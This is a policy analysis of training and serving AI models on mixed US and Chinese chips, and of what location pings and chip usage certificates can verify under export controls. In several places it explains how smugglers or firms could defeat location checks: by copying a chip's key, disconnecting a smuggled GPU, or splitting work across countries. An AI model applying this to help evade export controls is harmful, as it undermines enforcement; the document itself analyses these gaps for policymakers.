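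The clearest example with named chipmakers is much smaller. In *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) connected a server of eight Nvidia H200s to a server of eight AMD MI325Xs. The US government has offered case-by-case export licences for both chips. The AMD server ran either the first or second stage of a two-stage pipeline, with slightly fewer layers than the Nvidia server (for example, 15 against 17). Throughput was 98.2 percent of the all-Nvidia baseline for an 8-billion-parameter model and 94.4 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model. These figures appear to be per GPU, since the mixed run used 16 GPUs and the baseline used eight.

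Most of that small shortfall comes from the AMD chips being slower, so the split itself reduced training speed by only about 0.5 percent on the larger model and 2 percent on the smaller one. The loss curves closely matched those of the single-maker runs over 500 steps. But Hu and colleagues report that training often froze during development, and fixing this took a lot of debugging. They mixed makers only between pipeline stages because they expected unpredictable delays from mixing them in data or tensor parallelism.

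A badly planned pipeline can be slower than using only half the chips. In *MemX*, Meng, Sun and Zhu (2026) show this with chips from two unnamed vendors. The chips' ratings match those the paper gives for Biren's BR104P and Huawei's Ascend 910B, so both are probably Chinese. The faster chip had half the memory of the slower one. When a 32-layer model was divided according to the chips' speed, the faster chip ran out of memory. When it was divided according to their memory, the faster chip spent 59 percent of each cycle waiting. The chips had achieved 70 and 86 trillion operations a second on their own, but with this split they achieved 55 trillion together, 35 percent of their combined throughput.

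Meng and colleagues treat dividing a job among different chips as a planning problem. Their program lets chips with little memory recompute more of their intermediate results instead of storing them. It searched 31,240 possible arrangements in 26.5 seconds. They tested it on up to 20 physical GPUs and used simulations for clusters of 40 and 60.

ETH is sometimes relevant to mixed fleets, but each of its clusters used chips from a single maker. One combined three versions of Huawei's Ascend 910B, and the other combined Nvidia A100s and RTX 3090s. Yu and colleagues trained models of up to 175 billion parameters on 1,024 chips. ETH runs several complete pipelines side by side and gives the faster ones more text, rather than only varying the number of layers per stage. Dividing the text balances the load more finely than dividing the layers, because a batch contains many more sequences than a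 model has layers. Training was 1.2 to 2 times as fast as with two earlier systems for mixed chips.

The method depends on all-reduces between different kinds of chips at the end of every step. This is manageable among Huawei's chips, which share a communication library, but hard between chips from different makers without something like HetCCL. ETH is therefore good evidence that Chinese operators can combine several generations of domestic chips, but weaker evidence that they can add foreign chips in the same way.

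### Training over slow links

Engineers can also reduce how often the groups need to exchange data. In DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), a 2023 method, each group trains its own full copy of the model for H steps. The groups then average their changes to the weights and resume training from the result. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) puts the reduction in synchronization at roughly a factor of H compared with ordinary data parallelism.

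Synchronizing less often saves a lot of time on a slow line. At the speed of H2's 1,024-chip run, a step of 8 million tokens takes about 70 seconds. Sending 200 gigabytes of gradients over a 10-gigabit-per-second line takes another 160 seconds, so synchronizing after every step would more than triple the training time. Synchronizing after every 100 steps would add only about 2 percent. The line would be too slow for a pipeline, which at H2's speed needs about 15 gigabits per second in each direction at each boundary.

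This approach looks well suited to mixed fleets. Each maker's group of chips can use its own software for the whole model, and the groups exchange only a list of weight changes, which can go through the main processors. The groups could even be in different countries. However, every group needs enough memory for the entire model, while in a pipeline a group needs to hold only some of the layers.

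Dividing a job this way may also affect the quality of the model. According to *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025), DiLoCo has matched ordinary data parallelism at predicting text with up to eight copies of the model, and it tolerates delays of several seconds per synchronization. But there has been much less work on how well the resulting models do at practical tasks after further training. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* is more critical and says that DiLoCo's savings make the averaging worse, since copies that have trained apart for longer are harder to combine.

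Research has continued in 2026 with *HeLoCo*, on unlike devices; *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, on resilience; and *A Link Budget for Learning*, on what training across several data centers needs from long-distance fiber.

### Splitting inference into prefill and decode

Inference splits among different chips more naturally than training does, because it has two phases with different hardware needs. In prefill, the chips process the whole prompt at once, which is mostly arithmetic. In decode, they generate the answer one token at a time. For each token, they have to read the model's weights and the stored results for all the earlier text, called the KV cache, so memory speed is usually the limit. If different chips handle the two phases, the prefill chips have to send the KV cache to the decode chips.

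Some chips are much better at one phase than the other. *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (Usami, Vishwanath and Bethel, 2026) compared one Nvidia A100 with a GroqRack, a system of 72 cards from the US firm Groq. At its peak, the A100 read prompts about 40 times as fast as the GroqRack. When writing a single answer, the GroqRack took about 3 milliseconds per token, while the A100 took 12 to 14. But the A100 produced more tokens in total once it was handling more than four requests at a time. Each system ran both phases itself, so the study did not test a mixed system.

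Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PDD*, made a similar comparison for five unnamed vendors. They used long prompts of 64,000 tokens, of which 90 percent were already in the cache, and gave each system's throughput as a percentage of that of a server with eight H100s:

| Vendor | Model | Prefill | Decode | Relatively better at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | GLM-5 | 56.7% | 38.7% | Prefill |
| B | GLM-5 | 43.5% | 15.5% | Prefill |
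| C | GLM-4.7 | 41.7% | 56.4% | Decode |
| D | GLM-4.7 | 24.7% | 3.5% | Prefill |
| E | GLM-5 | 81.0% | 210.0% | Decode |

The last column is inferred from the other figures. Vendor E's chips are twice as good as H100s at decode, so an owner of both would use E for decode and H100s for prefill. Vendor C's chips are worse than H100s at both, but the gap is smaller at decode, so they could still be useful for that work. Vendor D's chips are hard to use for decode because it would take about 29 of its systems to match one H100 server. The vendors ran two different models, so the rows do not fairly rank the vendors.

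PDD's main test did not use any of these five. It paired 344 H100s for prefill with 256 H200s for decode, in two data centers joined by a 20-gigabit connection. Both chips are Nvidia's, and the H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory. The two sites together served 11.5 requests a second, compared with 9 for a single site with 704 H100s. After accounting for the price of the chips and the connection, that was 32 to 38 percent more requests per dollar. The team calls the results preliminary.

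The hard part was sending the KV cache between the two sites. At 80 requests a second, the prompts would produce at least 23 gigabytes of cache every second, or over 180 gigabits, nine times what the line could carry. PDD relied on AI agents mostly sending prompts that continue earlier ones. The decode site keeps the earlier cache, so the prefill site sends only the new part, which cuts traffic by up to ten times. When a prompt is mostly new, a few extra H100s at the prefill site start generating the answer while the cache is still being sent. These H100s generated 6 percent of all tokens. Adding them nearly halved the wait for the first token among the slowest tenth of requests, from at least 18.3 seconds to 9.8.

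Chen, Shi and colleagues at ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment company, split inference between different vendors' chips in *Disaggregated Prefill and Decoding Inference System for Large Language Model Serving* (2025). They used a "GPU B" with high speed and little memory for prefill, and a "GPU A" with 80 gigabytes of memory for decode. GPU A's rated speed and memory match those of an Nvidia A100, so the system may well have mixed US and Chinese chips.

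Chips from different makers arrange the KV cache differently in memory. ZTE's system flattened the cache into a single list of numbers before sending it, then rebuilt it in the other chip's format on arrival. The system also merged or split the data when the two groups of chips used different degrees of tensor parallelism. Throughput was 17 percent higher in one test and 30 percent higher in another than when the job was not divided between the groups. Some of that gain may come from having more chips, and the model had only 7 billion parameters. Still, the conversion is simple and does not depend on the size of the model.

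### Splitting by task

An operator can avoid most of these difficulties by giving whole tasks to different makers' chips, as Chinese developers already seem to do to some extent with training and inference. Only a file of the model's weights then has to move from one group of chips to the other. For a model with a trillion parameters, that file is about 2 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second line can carry in under half an hour.

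Domestic chips could also generate training data for a model that trains on foreign ones. A trillion tokens of text take up only a few terabytes, and the operator can generate them weeks in advance, so training doesn't have to wait for them.

Reinforcement learning requires more communication between the different makers' chips. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the training chips adjust the weights to make good attempts more likely. Another maker's chips can generate the attempts, since this is inference, but they need updated weights as training continues. For a model with 100 billion parameters, sending each update takes 160 seconds over a 10-gigabit-per-second line, or 4 seconds at 400 gigabits per second. The two sets of chips will also calculate slightly different probabilities from the same weights, so the training method has to tolerate these differences.

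Splitting a job by task among different makers' chips still requires software work. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes the work needed to run vLLM, a popular program for serving models, on Huawei's Ascend chips. The Ascend version is a separate codebase that replaces large parts of the original and supports only some of its features.

*JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) gives a small-scale example of a complete handover between chips of different makers. Its developers trained an image generator on 224 domestic K100 accelerators from Hygon, partly to depend less on foreign hardware, and then converted it to run on Android phones and iPhones. The training chips and the phones' processors never had to communicate. A much larger model could move from one maker's data center chips to another's in the same way.

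### Which splits are cheap, and what is unproven at frontier scale

The cost of a split depends mostly on how often the two groups must exchange data and whether they have to do arithmetic together:

| Split between makers | What crosses | How often | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| By task | Weights or text | Once, or after training updates | Low; mainly software for each maker |
| Prefill and decode | KV cache | Every request | Low on a fast network; needs careful caching on a slow one |
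| Pipeline stages | Activations and their gradients | Every micro-batch | Low with a good plan; very high with a bad one |
| Separate copies, as in DiLoCo | Weight changes | Every H steps | Little traffic; possible loss of quality |
| Ordinary data parallelism | All gradients | Every step | High; needs a shared library and a fast network |
| Tensor parallelism | Partial results | Several times per layer | Too high for most purposes |

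In the cheap arrangements, neither maker's chips carry out the whole job, which limits what their usage records can show.

Nobody has publicly shown a mixed training run at the scale of today's leading models. H2's largest cluster had 2,432 chips of two types, about a sixteenth as many as a 100-megawatt data center holds. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so H2's 1,024-chip run performed roughly 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP a second. At that rate, reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would take more than four years, and reaching 10²⁶ would take over 40. Faster chips would shorten this a lot, but a leading run would still need many more chips than anyone has reported mixing.

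The published tests are also short. H2 compared losses over 300 steps, and the AMD–Nvidia team compared them over 500. Training a model on 2 trillion tokens in batches of 8 million takes 250,000 steps. Small numerical differences between chips might average out over a run that long, or they might cause trouble. Frequent freezes would also be expensive, because tens of thousands of chips would sit idle.

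The H2, HETHUB, MemX and AMD–Nvidia teams all trained models in which every token passes through all the weights. Many leading models, including DeepSeek's, are instead divided into "experts", and each token goes to only a few of them. The experts usually sit on different chips, so tokens must travel between chips within many of the layers. Yu and colleagues say ETH's planning and gradient exchange would both have to change to handle this. An operator could keep each layer's experts on one maker's chips and still use a pipeline between makers, but the load on each expert varies with the text, which makes the pipeline stages harder to balance.

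There is good evidence that chips with incompatible software can share a job, but only some circumstantial evidence that US and Chinese chips have done so, partly because the chips are often not identified. H2 and ZTE do not name theirs, HETHUB names only some, and HetCCL's paper cites confidentiality. A Chinese developer with enough engineers could probably run a pipeline across a few thousand H200s and Ascends today, but it would have little reason to take the trouble if either group of chips could do the job alone.

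## What location checks establish when only some chips carry them

A location check works on one chip at a time, so domestic chips in the same building don't affect the result. But the owner of a mixed fleet can do a great deal of AI work while every chip is in a permitted location, and location checks don't limit that work.

### How a timed reply limits a chip's distance

The leading method is ping-based location verification, which measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. It relies on landmark servers, whose locations the Verifier already knows and trusts. A check has four steps:

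1. A landmark server sends the chip a new random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends the signature back.
3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature against the chip's public key.
4. The Verifier converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance.

The last step uses a simple formula:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Signals in ordinary optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of the speed of light. A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore means the chip is within 200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 km of the server.

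The chip is usually much closer to the Verifier than the maximum distance implied by its reply time, because cables rarely run straight, routers delay messages, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. Every extra millisecond adds 100 km to the limit. The Verifier can reduce this overestimate by repeating the check and keeping the fastest reply, since each reply gives a valid limit.

Subtracting the chip's signing time is riskier. If the chip normally takes 4 of the 10 milliseconds to sign, the Verifier could subtract them and lower the limit to 600 km. But if the owner gets the chip to sign in 1 millisecond, the chip could be up to 300 km beyond that limit.

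The distance limit also depends on the assumed signal speed. Radio links and some newer fibers carry signals at almost the speed of light (300 km per millisecond). A smuggler with such a link could answer within 10 milliseconds from 1,500 km away, so a cautious Verifier would assume the higher speed and accept a wider distance limit.

A chip's owner can delay its reply to a server but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows, so a fast enough reply proves that the chip is near the server. CNAS (2025) describes the purpose of the check as letting an owner prove that a controlled chip is not in China. A slow or missing reply means only that the owner has not proved this, not that the chip is far from the server.

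GPS is more precise but less suitable. Its signals are too weak to get through data center walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

### Server placement and key security

The Verifier needs a server close enough to the chip for the distance limit to exclude forbidden territory. Singapore is nearly 2,000 km from the Chinese island of Hainan, so a reply to a Singapore server within 13 milliseconds rules out Hainan and the mainland even if the signal travels at the speed of light. A chip in southern Malaysia should easily reply in that time. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border. To rule out China, a chip there would have to answer a Hanoi server within 1.4 milliseconds if the signal is assumed to travel at fiber speed, or 0.9 milliseconds at the speed of light, and a slow signature alone could take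 that long.

Using several servers narrows the area, because each one places the chip within a circle and the chip must be where all the circles overlap. Suppose a chip answers a Singapore server in 5 milliseconds and a Bangkok server in 14. At the speed of light in fiber, it is within 500 km of Singapore and 1,400 km of Bangkok, so it could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in most of Borneo. The Singapore reply alone would show that the chip is not in China.

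Location checks don't work if the owner can copy the chip's private key. A smuggler with a copy could run the chip in Shenzhen while a cheap computer in Johor signs the replies. The signatures would be genuine and the timing accurate, but the check would wrongly place the chip near Johor. Without the key, the computer in Johor would have to forward each random number to Shenzhen and wait for the signature. That detour of about 2,600 km each way adds at least 26 milliseconds at fiber speed, so the chip would fail the check.

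The Verifier also has to trust the landmark servers. If a server supposedly in Singapore is really in Guangdong, smuggled chips in southern China will pass the location check.

### CSET's case for pings, and its doubts

*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), assesses location verification methods by four criteria: verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability.

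The study covers in-person, mail and video inspections, inventory management software, and three kinds of geolocation: GPS, pings, and estimates based on which networks a chip connects to. Only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Feldgoise told Tavenner (2026) that the other methods all fell short on security, and that some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy.

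To compare the two methods that passed, the team estimated what each would cost and how many diverted chips it would find across more than 10 million modeled scenarios. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. The ranking is therefore robust to the model's inputs, although all the scenarios share its basic assumptions.

*Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that about 70 random data center inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting a randomly chosen chip's diversion within six months. The inspections would cost about $2.5 million a year per million chips. That is only about $3,000 per inspection, which seems low for sending inspectors to data centers around the world.

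Transformer reports an IAPS estimate that pings would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Pings and inspections would therefore cost similar amounts for the first few million chips. Beyond that, the number of inspections grows with the number of chips, while the same landmark servers can check many more chips.

IAPS's earlier paper *Location Verification for AI Chips* put the cost of setting up a software-only system and running it for several years at under $1 million. That would barely pay for 100 dedicated servers, so the system would probably have to use existing ones, as a demonstration on H100s did with servers from Google's cloud. CSET calls the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial".

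CSET prefers a centralized ping system, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. Its main recommendations are:

- One organization should know where each chip is supposed to be and check it, even after the chip changes hands. This could be BIS (the Commerce Department's export control bureau), the chip designers or a trusted third party.
- A third party certified by BIS should run the landmark servers and the servers that collect the results, to avoid conflicts of interest.
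- BIS should start by letting companies choose any method that meets the criteria, and decide after a trial period whether to require a particular one.

According to the study, however, location checks have significant shortcomings that limit their net value and have received too little attention. Accuracy is one limit. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) gives CSET's figure as about 20 miles (32 km) at best, which corresponds to a signal round trip of 0.3 milliseconds. That is accurate enough to identify the country in most cases, but not the building.

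Owners may also fail to comply, and smugglers can spend money to get around the checks. Feldgoise counts that expense as a benefit because it makes smuggling less profitable, but told Tavenner that nobody can know how much smuggling it would deter. CSET therefore expects location checks mainly to produce leads for investigators.

### The Chip Security Act

BIS has previously accepted checks based on reply delay as one way for companies to verify that chips had not left the intended country. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* notes that BIS required companies to be able to verify this for *National Validated End User* status, which let them receive advanced chips abroad, and that it explicitly allowed delay-based methods. The program was part of the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, most of which BIS has since rescinded.

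The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would apply much more widely. Members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes that version as covering chips in export categories 3A090 and 4A090, which include advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them. Exporters would have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The deadline for adding security mechanisms was 180 days after the bill became law.

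In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act with a longer deadline. Under its main provisions, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Department would have one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification, "to the maximum extent practicable", of whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip.

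The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, so it need not be in the chip. Commerce decides which options count. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft allows facility inspections, company attestations (statements by a company, not messages signed by a chip) or pings. Nvidia staff reportedly told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, that they could implement the measures.

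This choice could make the law much weaker than the system CSET recommends. CSET found inventory software not secure enough, yet the bill lists periodic inventories as acceptable. Rehman, a blogger without legal training, rightly points out that the bill's "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so an owner could move chips before the auditors arrive. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, argues that on-site audits are useful for data centers that can't answer pings because they have no outside connection.

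The fund also says companies would hold the location data and notify the government only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This could fit CSET's design if Nvidia checked all the chips it made, but it would be much less reliable if each owner checked its own.

In early December 2026, the Chip Security Act was still not law. Its supporters were trying to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill:

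- In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article posted by Senator Jim Banks's office, reported that a package of amendments to the Senate's defense bill would include it.
- By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defense bill, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*.
- On November 18, Rehman wrote that the Act was still under negotiation, with the final text of the defense bill expected in December.
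- On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

If the March text became law in December, Commerce would have until December 2027 to impose the requirement, which would then apply to chips when companies export or transfer them. It would have little effect on the hundreds of thousands of chips already smuggled into China, because their owners are unlikely to add a security mechanism when reselling them.

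### Nvidia's requirement for foreign cloud companies

Nvidia has acted sooner than Congress. On November 30, 2026, it announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, which had been voluntary until then. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The tool is meant to let them verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Earlier that month, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* had reported a narrower requirement, that cloud companies join a monitoring program to become official Nvidia partners.

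Fleet Intelligence uses server data and communication delays to check whether chips are at authorized locations, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia says the system covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs, but this worldwide total isn't broken down by country. Even if all of them were Blackwell B200s, they would provide little more than 1 percent of the computing power of AI chips sold from 2022 to 2025, which totals roughly 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e).

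The new requirement should raise that number, but Nvidia gave no start date, as Voltgrid News pointed out. Fleet Intelligence also can't attest the many Hopper chips in rental fleets, so for these it presumably has to rely on software on a server that the owner controls. This is a limit of the service more than of the chips, since the H100 demonstration used a Hopper chip's own signed identity.

The other gap in a requirement for cloud companies is that many smugglers are not neoclouds. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that smuggling usually runs through a shell company or distributor. The requirement could expose missing chips at a firm like Megaspeed, but not at a distributor that never claimed to run a cloud.

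### The remote-access rule

The Commerce Department's newest rule is about who uses a chip. BIS (2026) said it was meant to stop Chinese and other restricted users from getting around export controls by renting chips in third countries. BIS filed it on November 16, 2026, and it took effect on November 19, with public comments open until January 19, 2027.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, a company needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies from China (including Hong Kong), Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A company counts as being from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there.

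Computing power counts as significant above 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by how many bits each number uses. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. At 40 percent of full speed, that many chips would take a little over a year to perform 10²⁵ FLOP.

The rule adds together the computing power of "linked" data centers, which share resources and workloads as a unified whole. Otherwise a Chinese firm could rent 700 H100s from each of ten cloud companies and train one model across all of them with a method like DiLoCo, reaching 10²⁵ FLOP in about six weeks. The definition may well cover this arrangement, but each cloud company would see only its own part and might not know about the others.

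Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get a licence. Those that don't may "face future export restrictions", so the threat is mainly to their supply of new chips. The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many US-owned buyers.

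### A smuggled chip beside domestic chips

IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* distinguishes three things a government may want to verify: where a chip ends up, who has it or can use it, and whether anyone uses it for a prohibited purpose. Location checks address only the first, which is enough to expose a smuggled chip because the violation is that the chip is somewhere it isn't allowed to be.

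Suppose a reseller registers a Blackwell server at a data center in Johor and then ships it to Shenzhen, where the buyer installs it beside Huawei Ascends. The GPUs could respond to a Singapore server in a millisecond or two from Johor, but they need at least 26 milliseconds from Shenzhen, so they fail every check. The Ascends can't respond in their place without the GPUs' keys.

A GPU that stops answering location checks keeps working. Its owner can disconnect it from the internet, because sharing a job with Ascend chips requires only a network inside the data center. The GPU can still run one stage of a training pipeline, or do the prefill for answers that the Ascends then decode, as well as one that passes its checks, so the checks don't limit which jobs the mixed fleet can run.

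A server that doesn't respond to a location check might be in China, but it might also be broken, in storage or in a data center with no outside connection. IAPS recommends combining location checks with a central registry of chips, so that the Verifier knows which chips should respond and who last took responsibility for each one. That party may be hard to find, because the shell companies used in smuggling schemes tend to disappear.

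Even so, repeated checks would have helped in the case CNAS described, in which a smuggler fooled inspectors in Malaysia. A monthly check would have shown that all 2,400 chips had stopped responding soon after the inspection, in time to block the smuggler's next order.

Smaller shipments are harder to act on. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one server with eight H100s. One missing server is unlikely to justify an investigation, but many missing from the same reseller would.

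Location checks could flag only a minority of the computing power in China. By ChinaTalk's count, smuggled chips supply about a quarter of it, or about a third using Epoch AI's higher estimate of smuggling. The rest comes from domestic chips and from foreign chips that Chinese firms bought legally, and both kinds are where they are supposed to be.

### A licensed chip beside domestic chips in China

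An H200 that the US government has licensed for a Chinese company should pass a location check when it is in China. The check is then useful only for showing that the chip is at the approved site, which requires much more precision than showing that it is outside China.

Location checks based on timed replies may not be precise enough to detect some moves. A check accurate to 20 miles (32 km) could show that a chip had moved from Shanghai to Beijing, but not that it had moved from an internet company's data center to a military laboratory across town. It would barely distinguish Hong Kong, where hundreds of thousands of H200s were reportedly waiting in November, from Shenzhen, about 30 km away, although that move makes little difference under US export rules, which treat Hong Kong as part of China.

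Locating a chip even to within 20 miles would require landmark servers nearby, and the Chinese government would have to allow them. Without them, checks would have to rely on servers abroad. Hohhot, in Inner Mongolia, attracts large data centers with cheap land and power, and is about 1,350 km from Seoul. A signal traveling at fiber speed would need at least 13.5 milliseconds for the round trip. That time would show only that the chip was within about 1,350 km of Seoul, an area that includes Beijing and much of northern China. Servers in other neighboring countries could shrink the area, but not to a single city.

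A licensed chip's owner has more reason to cooperate than a smuggler does, since a company that fails to answer might be denied its next licence. If the owner cooperated, the Verifier would get a list of the licensed chips in each area, and so a minimum for the computing power there, but would not learn how many domestic chips were beside them. Location checks on a site with 10,000 H200s would give the same results if the owner added enough Ascend chips to triple the site's computing power.

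The results of location checks also wouldn't depend on who used the H200s or for what job. The company named on the licence could use the chips itself or rent them to somebody else over the internet. The H200s could also process prompts while Ascends generate the answers. Location checks therefore can't show whether the seller has met the licence conditions on remote access. Regulators would need customer records or evidence from the chips about the work they had done.

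### A chip in Malaysia rented by a Chinese firm

A US chip in Johor that a Chinese company rents will also pass even a perfect location check, since the chip is where it should be. This is a serious limit because ChinaTalk's central estimate of the computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad, about 1 million H100e, is larger than its estimate for all the foreign chips in China.

Since November, the remote-access rule has made licensing depend on the customer as well as the country. If a Chinese customer's share of the data center is above the threshold, the cloud company needs a licence for the next chips it buys for that work, and an existing site has until February to get one. To enforce this, BIS must know who the customer is, who owns it, and how much computing power it rents. The timing of a chip's replies can't show any of this, because the chip is in the same place whether its user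 is in Kuala Lumpur or Beijing.

Location checks can still support the rule by confirming that the chips are at the data center whose customer records BIS is examining. If a cloud company has bought 10,000 GPUs and location checks place only 6,000 in Johor, the customer records there can't account for all of its chips. The checks would also make it harder to pass off smuggled chips as part of a legal rental business.

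The cloud company might install domestic chips in the same building in Malaysia. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule applies to US chips even when a company has combined them with foreign-made equipment, so it would still cover the Nvidia chips there.

Firms are more likely to divide the work between countries. A Chinese firm could train a model on rented US chips in Johor, send the weights home, and run the model on Ascend chips in China. No chip would leave its approved location. The January 2025 rule created an export category for the weights of some advanced models, but BIS never enforced that rule, and the November rule removed the category.

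## What usage records from some chips show about a job run on many

A usage record can show what work a chip has done, which a location check can't. With good enough records, a Chinese company could show that its licensed H200s were used that month to run a chatbot and not to train a model for the military. But each chip can record only its own part of a job, and in a mixed fleet some of the chips that share the job may record nothing.

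### Meters, logs and certificates

Proposals for usage records differ in how much they record:

- A usage meter gives a signed total, such as the number of operations or hours of use.
- A signed log lists what happened while the chip ran, such as which programs the owner loaded and which devices the chip exchanged data with.
- A workload certificate links a result to its origins. It might state that a model came from particular code and data, or that an answer came from a particular model and prompt.

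A meter is the easiest of these controls to build. In O'Gara and colleagues' version, the chip counts clock cycles or another measure of activity and cryptographically signs the total. According to Ansari, the H100 already has counters for FLOP, instructions, memory use and NVLink traffic. But these counters are meant for debugging, and software can access them through the firmware, so Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a meter if the chip's owner is hostile.

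Logs can also help a Verifier guess what kind of work the chips are doing. Ansari reports that researchers have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signals such as power draw and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested this method against owners who disguise their jobs, and its accuracy falls when a job runs across several cloud providers.

Checking rules about what a model can do requires a certificate showing which model the chips ran. Suppose an agreement requires a company to test a model for safety before releasing it. A chip could compute a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the model's weights during the test, and the chips that later serve the model could do the same. Matching hashes would show that the company had released the model it tested. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that this method is one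 to four years away and leaves open whether existing AI chips are secure enough for it.

### How a chip would produce a certificate

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, outline how secure boot could lead to a certificate:

1. The chip starts with approved system software, which stays in place for as long as the chip runs. This software can sign messages with a private key that the Prover can't read.
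2. The Prover loads a job and declares whether it is training or inference, and where in memory the weights and data will be.
3. The system software compares the declaration with the code and with how the data actually moves. In training, for example, the numbers declared as weights should be involved in all-reduces and should leave the cluster at the end.
4. The system software signs a certificate, or signs a log that the Verifier can test later.
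5. The Verifier checks that no certificates are missing. The chip might keep a count of certificates that can only go up, or each certificate might state how many chip-hours the job took.

If 2,000 chips run for 58 days, they provide about 2.8 million chip-hours. If their certificates add up to only 2 million, the Prover has to explain the rest.

Checking the declaration is the hardest step. Baker and colleagues warn that a Prover could hide a forbidden model's weights in output that looks harmless, so the system software would have to examine what happens inside the cluster as well as what goes in and out.

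Confidential computing is optional in this design, but it would let a Verifier test a model without seeing its weights or showing the Prover the test questions. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software.

Today's attestation covers much less than a certificate would. On Nvidia's Blackwell systems, the signed measurement describes the software loaded at launch, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). The Verifier would have to rely on that software to record accurately what happened afterward. Blackwell also encrypts the NVLink connections between GPUs. The H100 encrypts neither those connections nor the GPU's own memory, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). The H200s that the US government has licensed for China belong to the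 same generation as the H100, so they are a poor starting point for certificates that cover many chips.

### A training job with its early layers on equipped chips

Even perfect certificates would leave gaps when a job is split. Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters and 96 layers on 20 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the job takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

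The company puts the first 32 layers on 2,000 equipped chips that are as fast as H200s, and the other 64 on 4,000 domestic chips of similar speed. At 40 percent of full speed, the run takes about 58 days. The equipped chips do a third of the work, or 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Each token crosses the boundary between the two groups as 8,192 numbers of two bytes each. Over the whole run, the equipped chips send about 330 petabytes of activations to the domestic chips and receive the same amount of gradients back.

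| Record from the equipped chips | What it shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Usage meter | 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of work | Whether this was part of a larger job |
| Signed log | Also the programs loaded and the 330 petabytes sent and received | What the other devices computed |
| Workload certificate | Also the training text and the weights of 32 layers | The other 64 layers and the total size of the job |

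The certificate is therefore useful for a rule about training data, since the early layers take in the text. It is much less useful for a rule about the model, because the Verifier can't run a safety test on a third of a model without the last layers, which produce the answers.

The certificate doesn't fully describe the training either. The last layers make the predictions, and the chips that hold them compute the errors. The company could use different targets from the ones it declared, and the equipped chips would still receive gradients in the same format. Those chips could sign an exact record of the gradients, but the record wouldn't show where the gradients came from.

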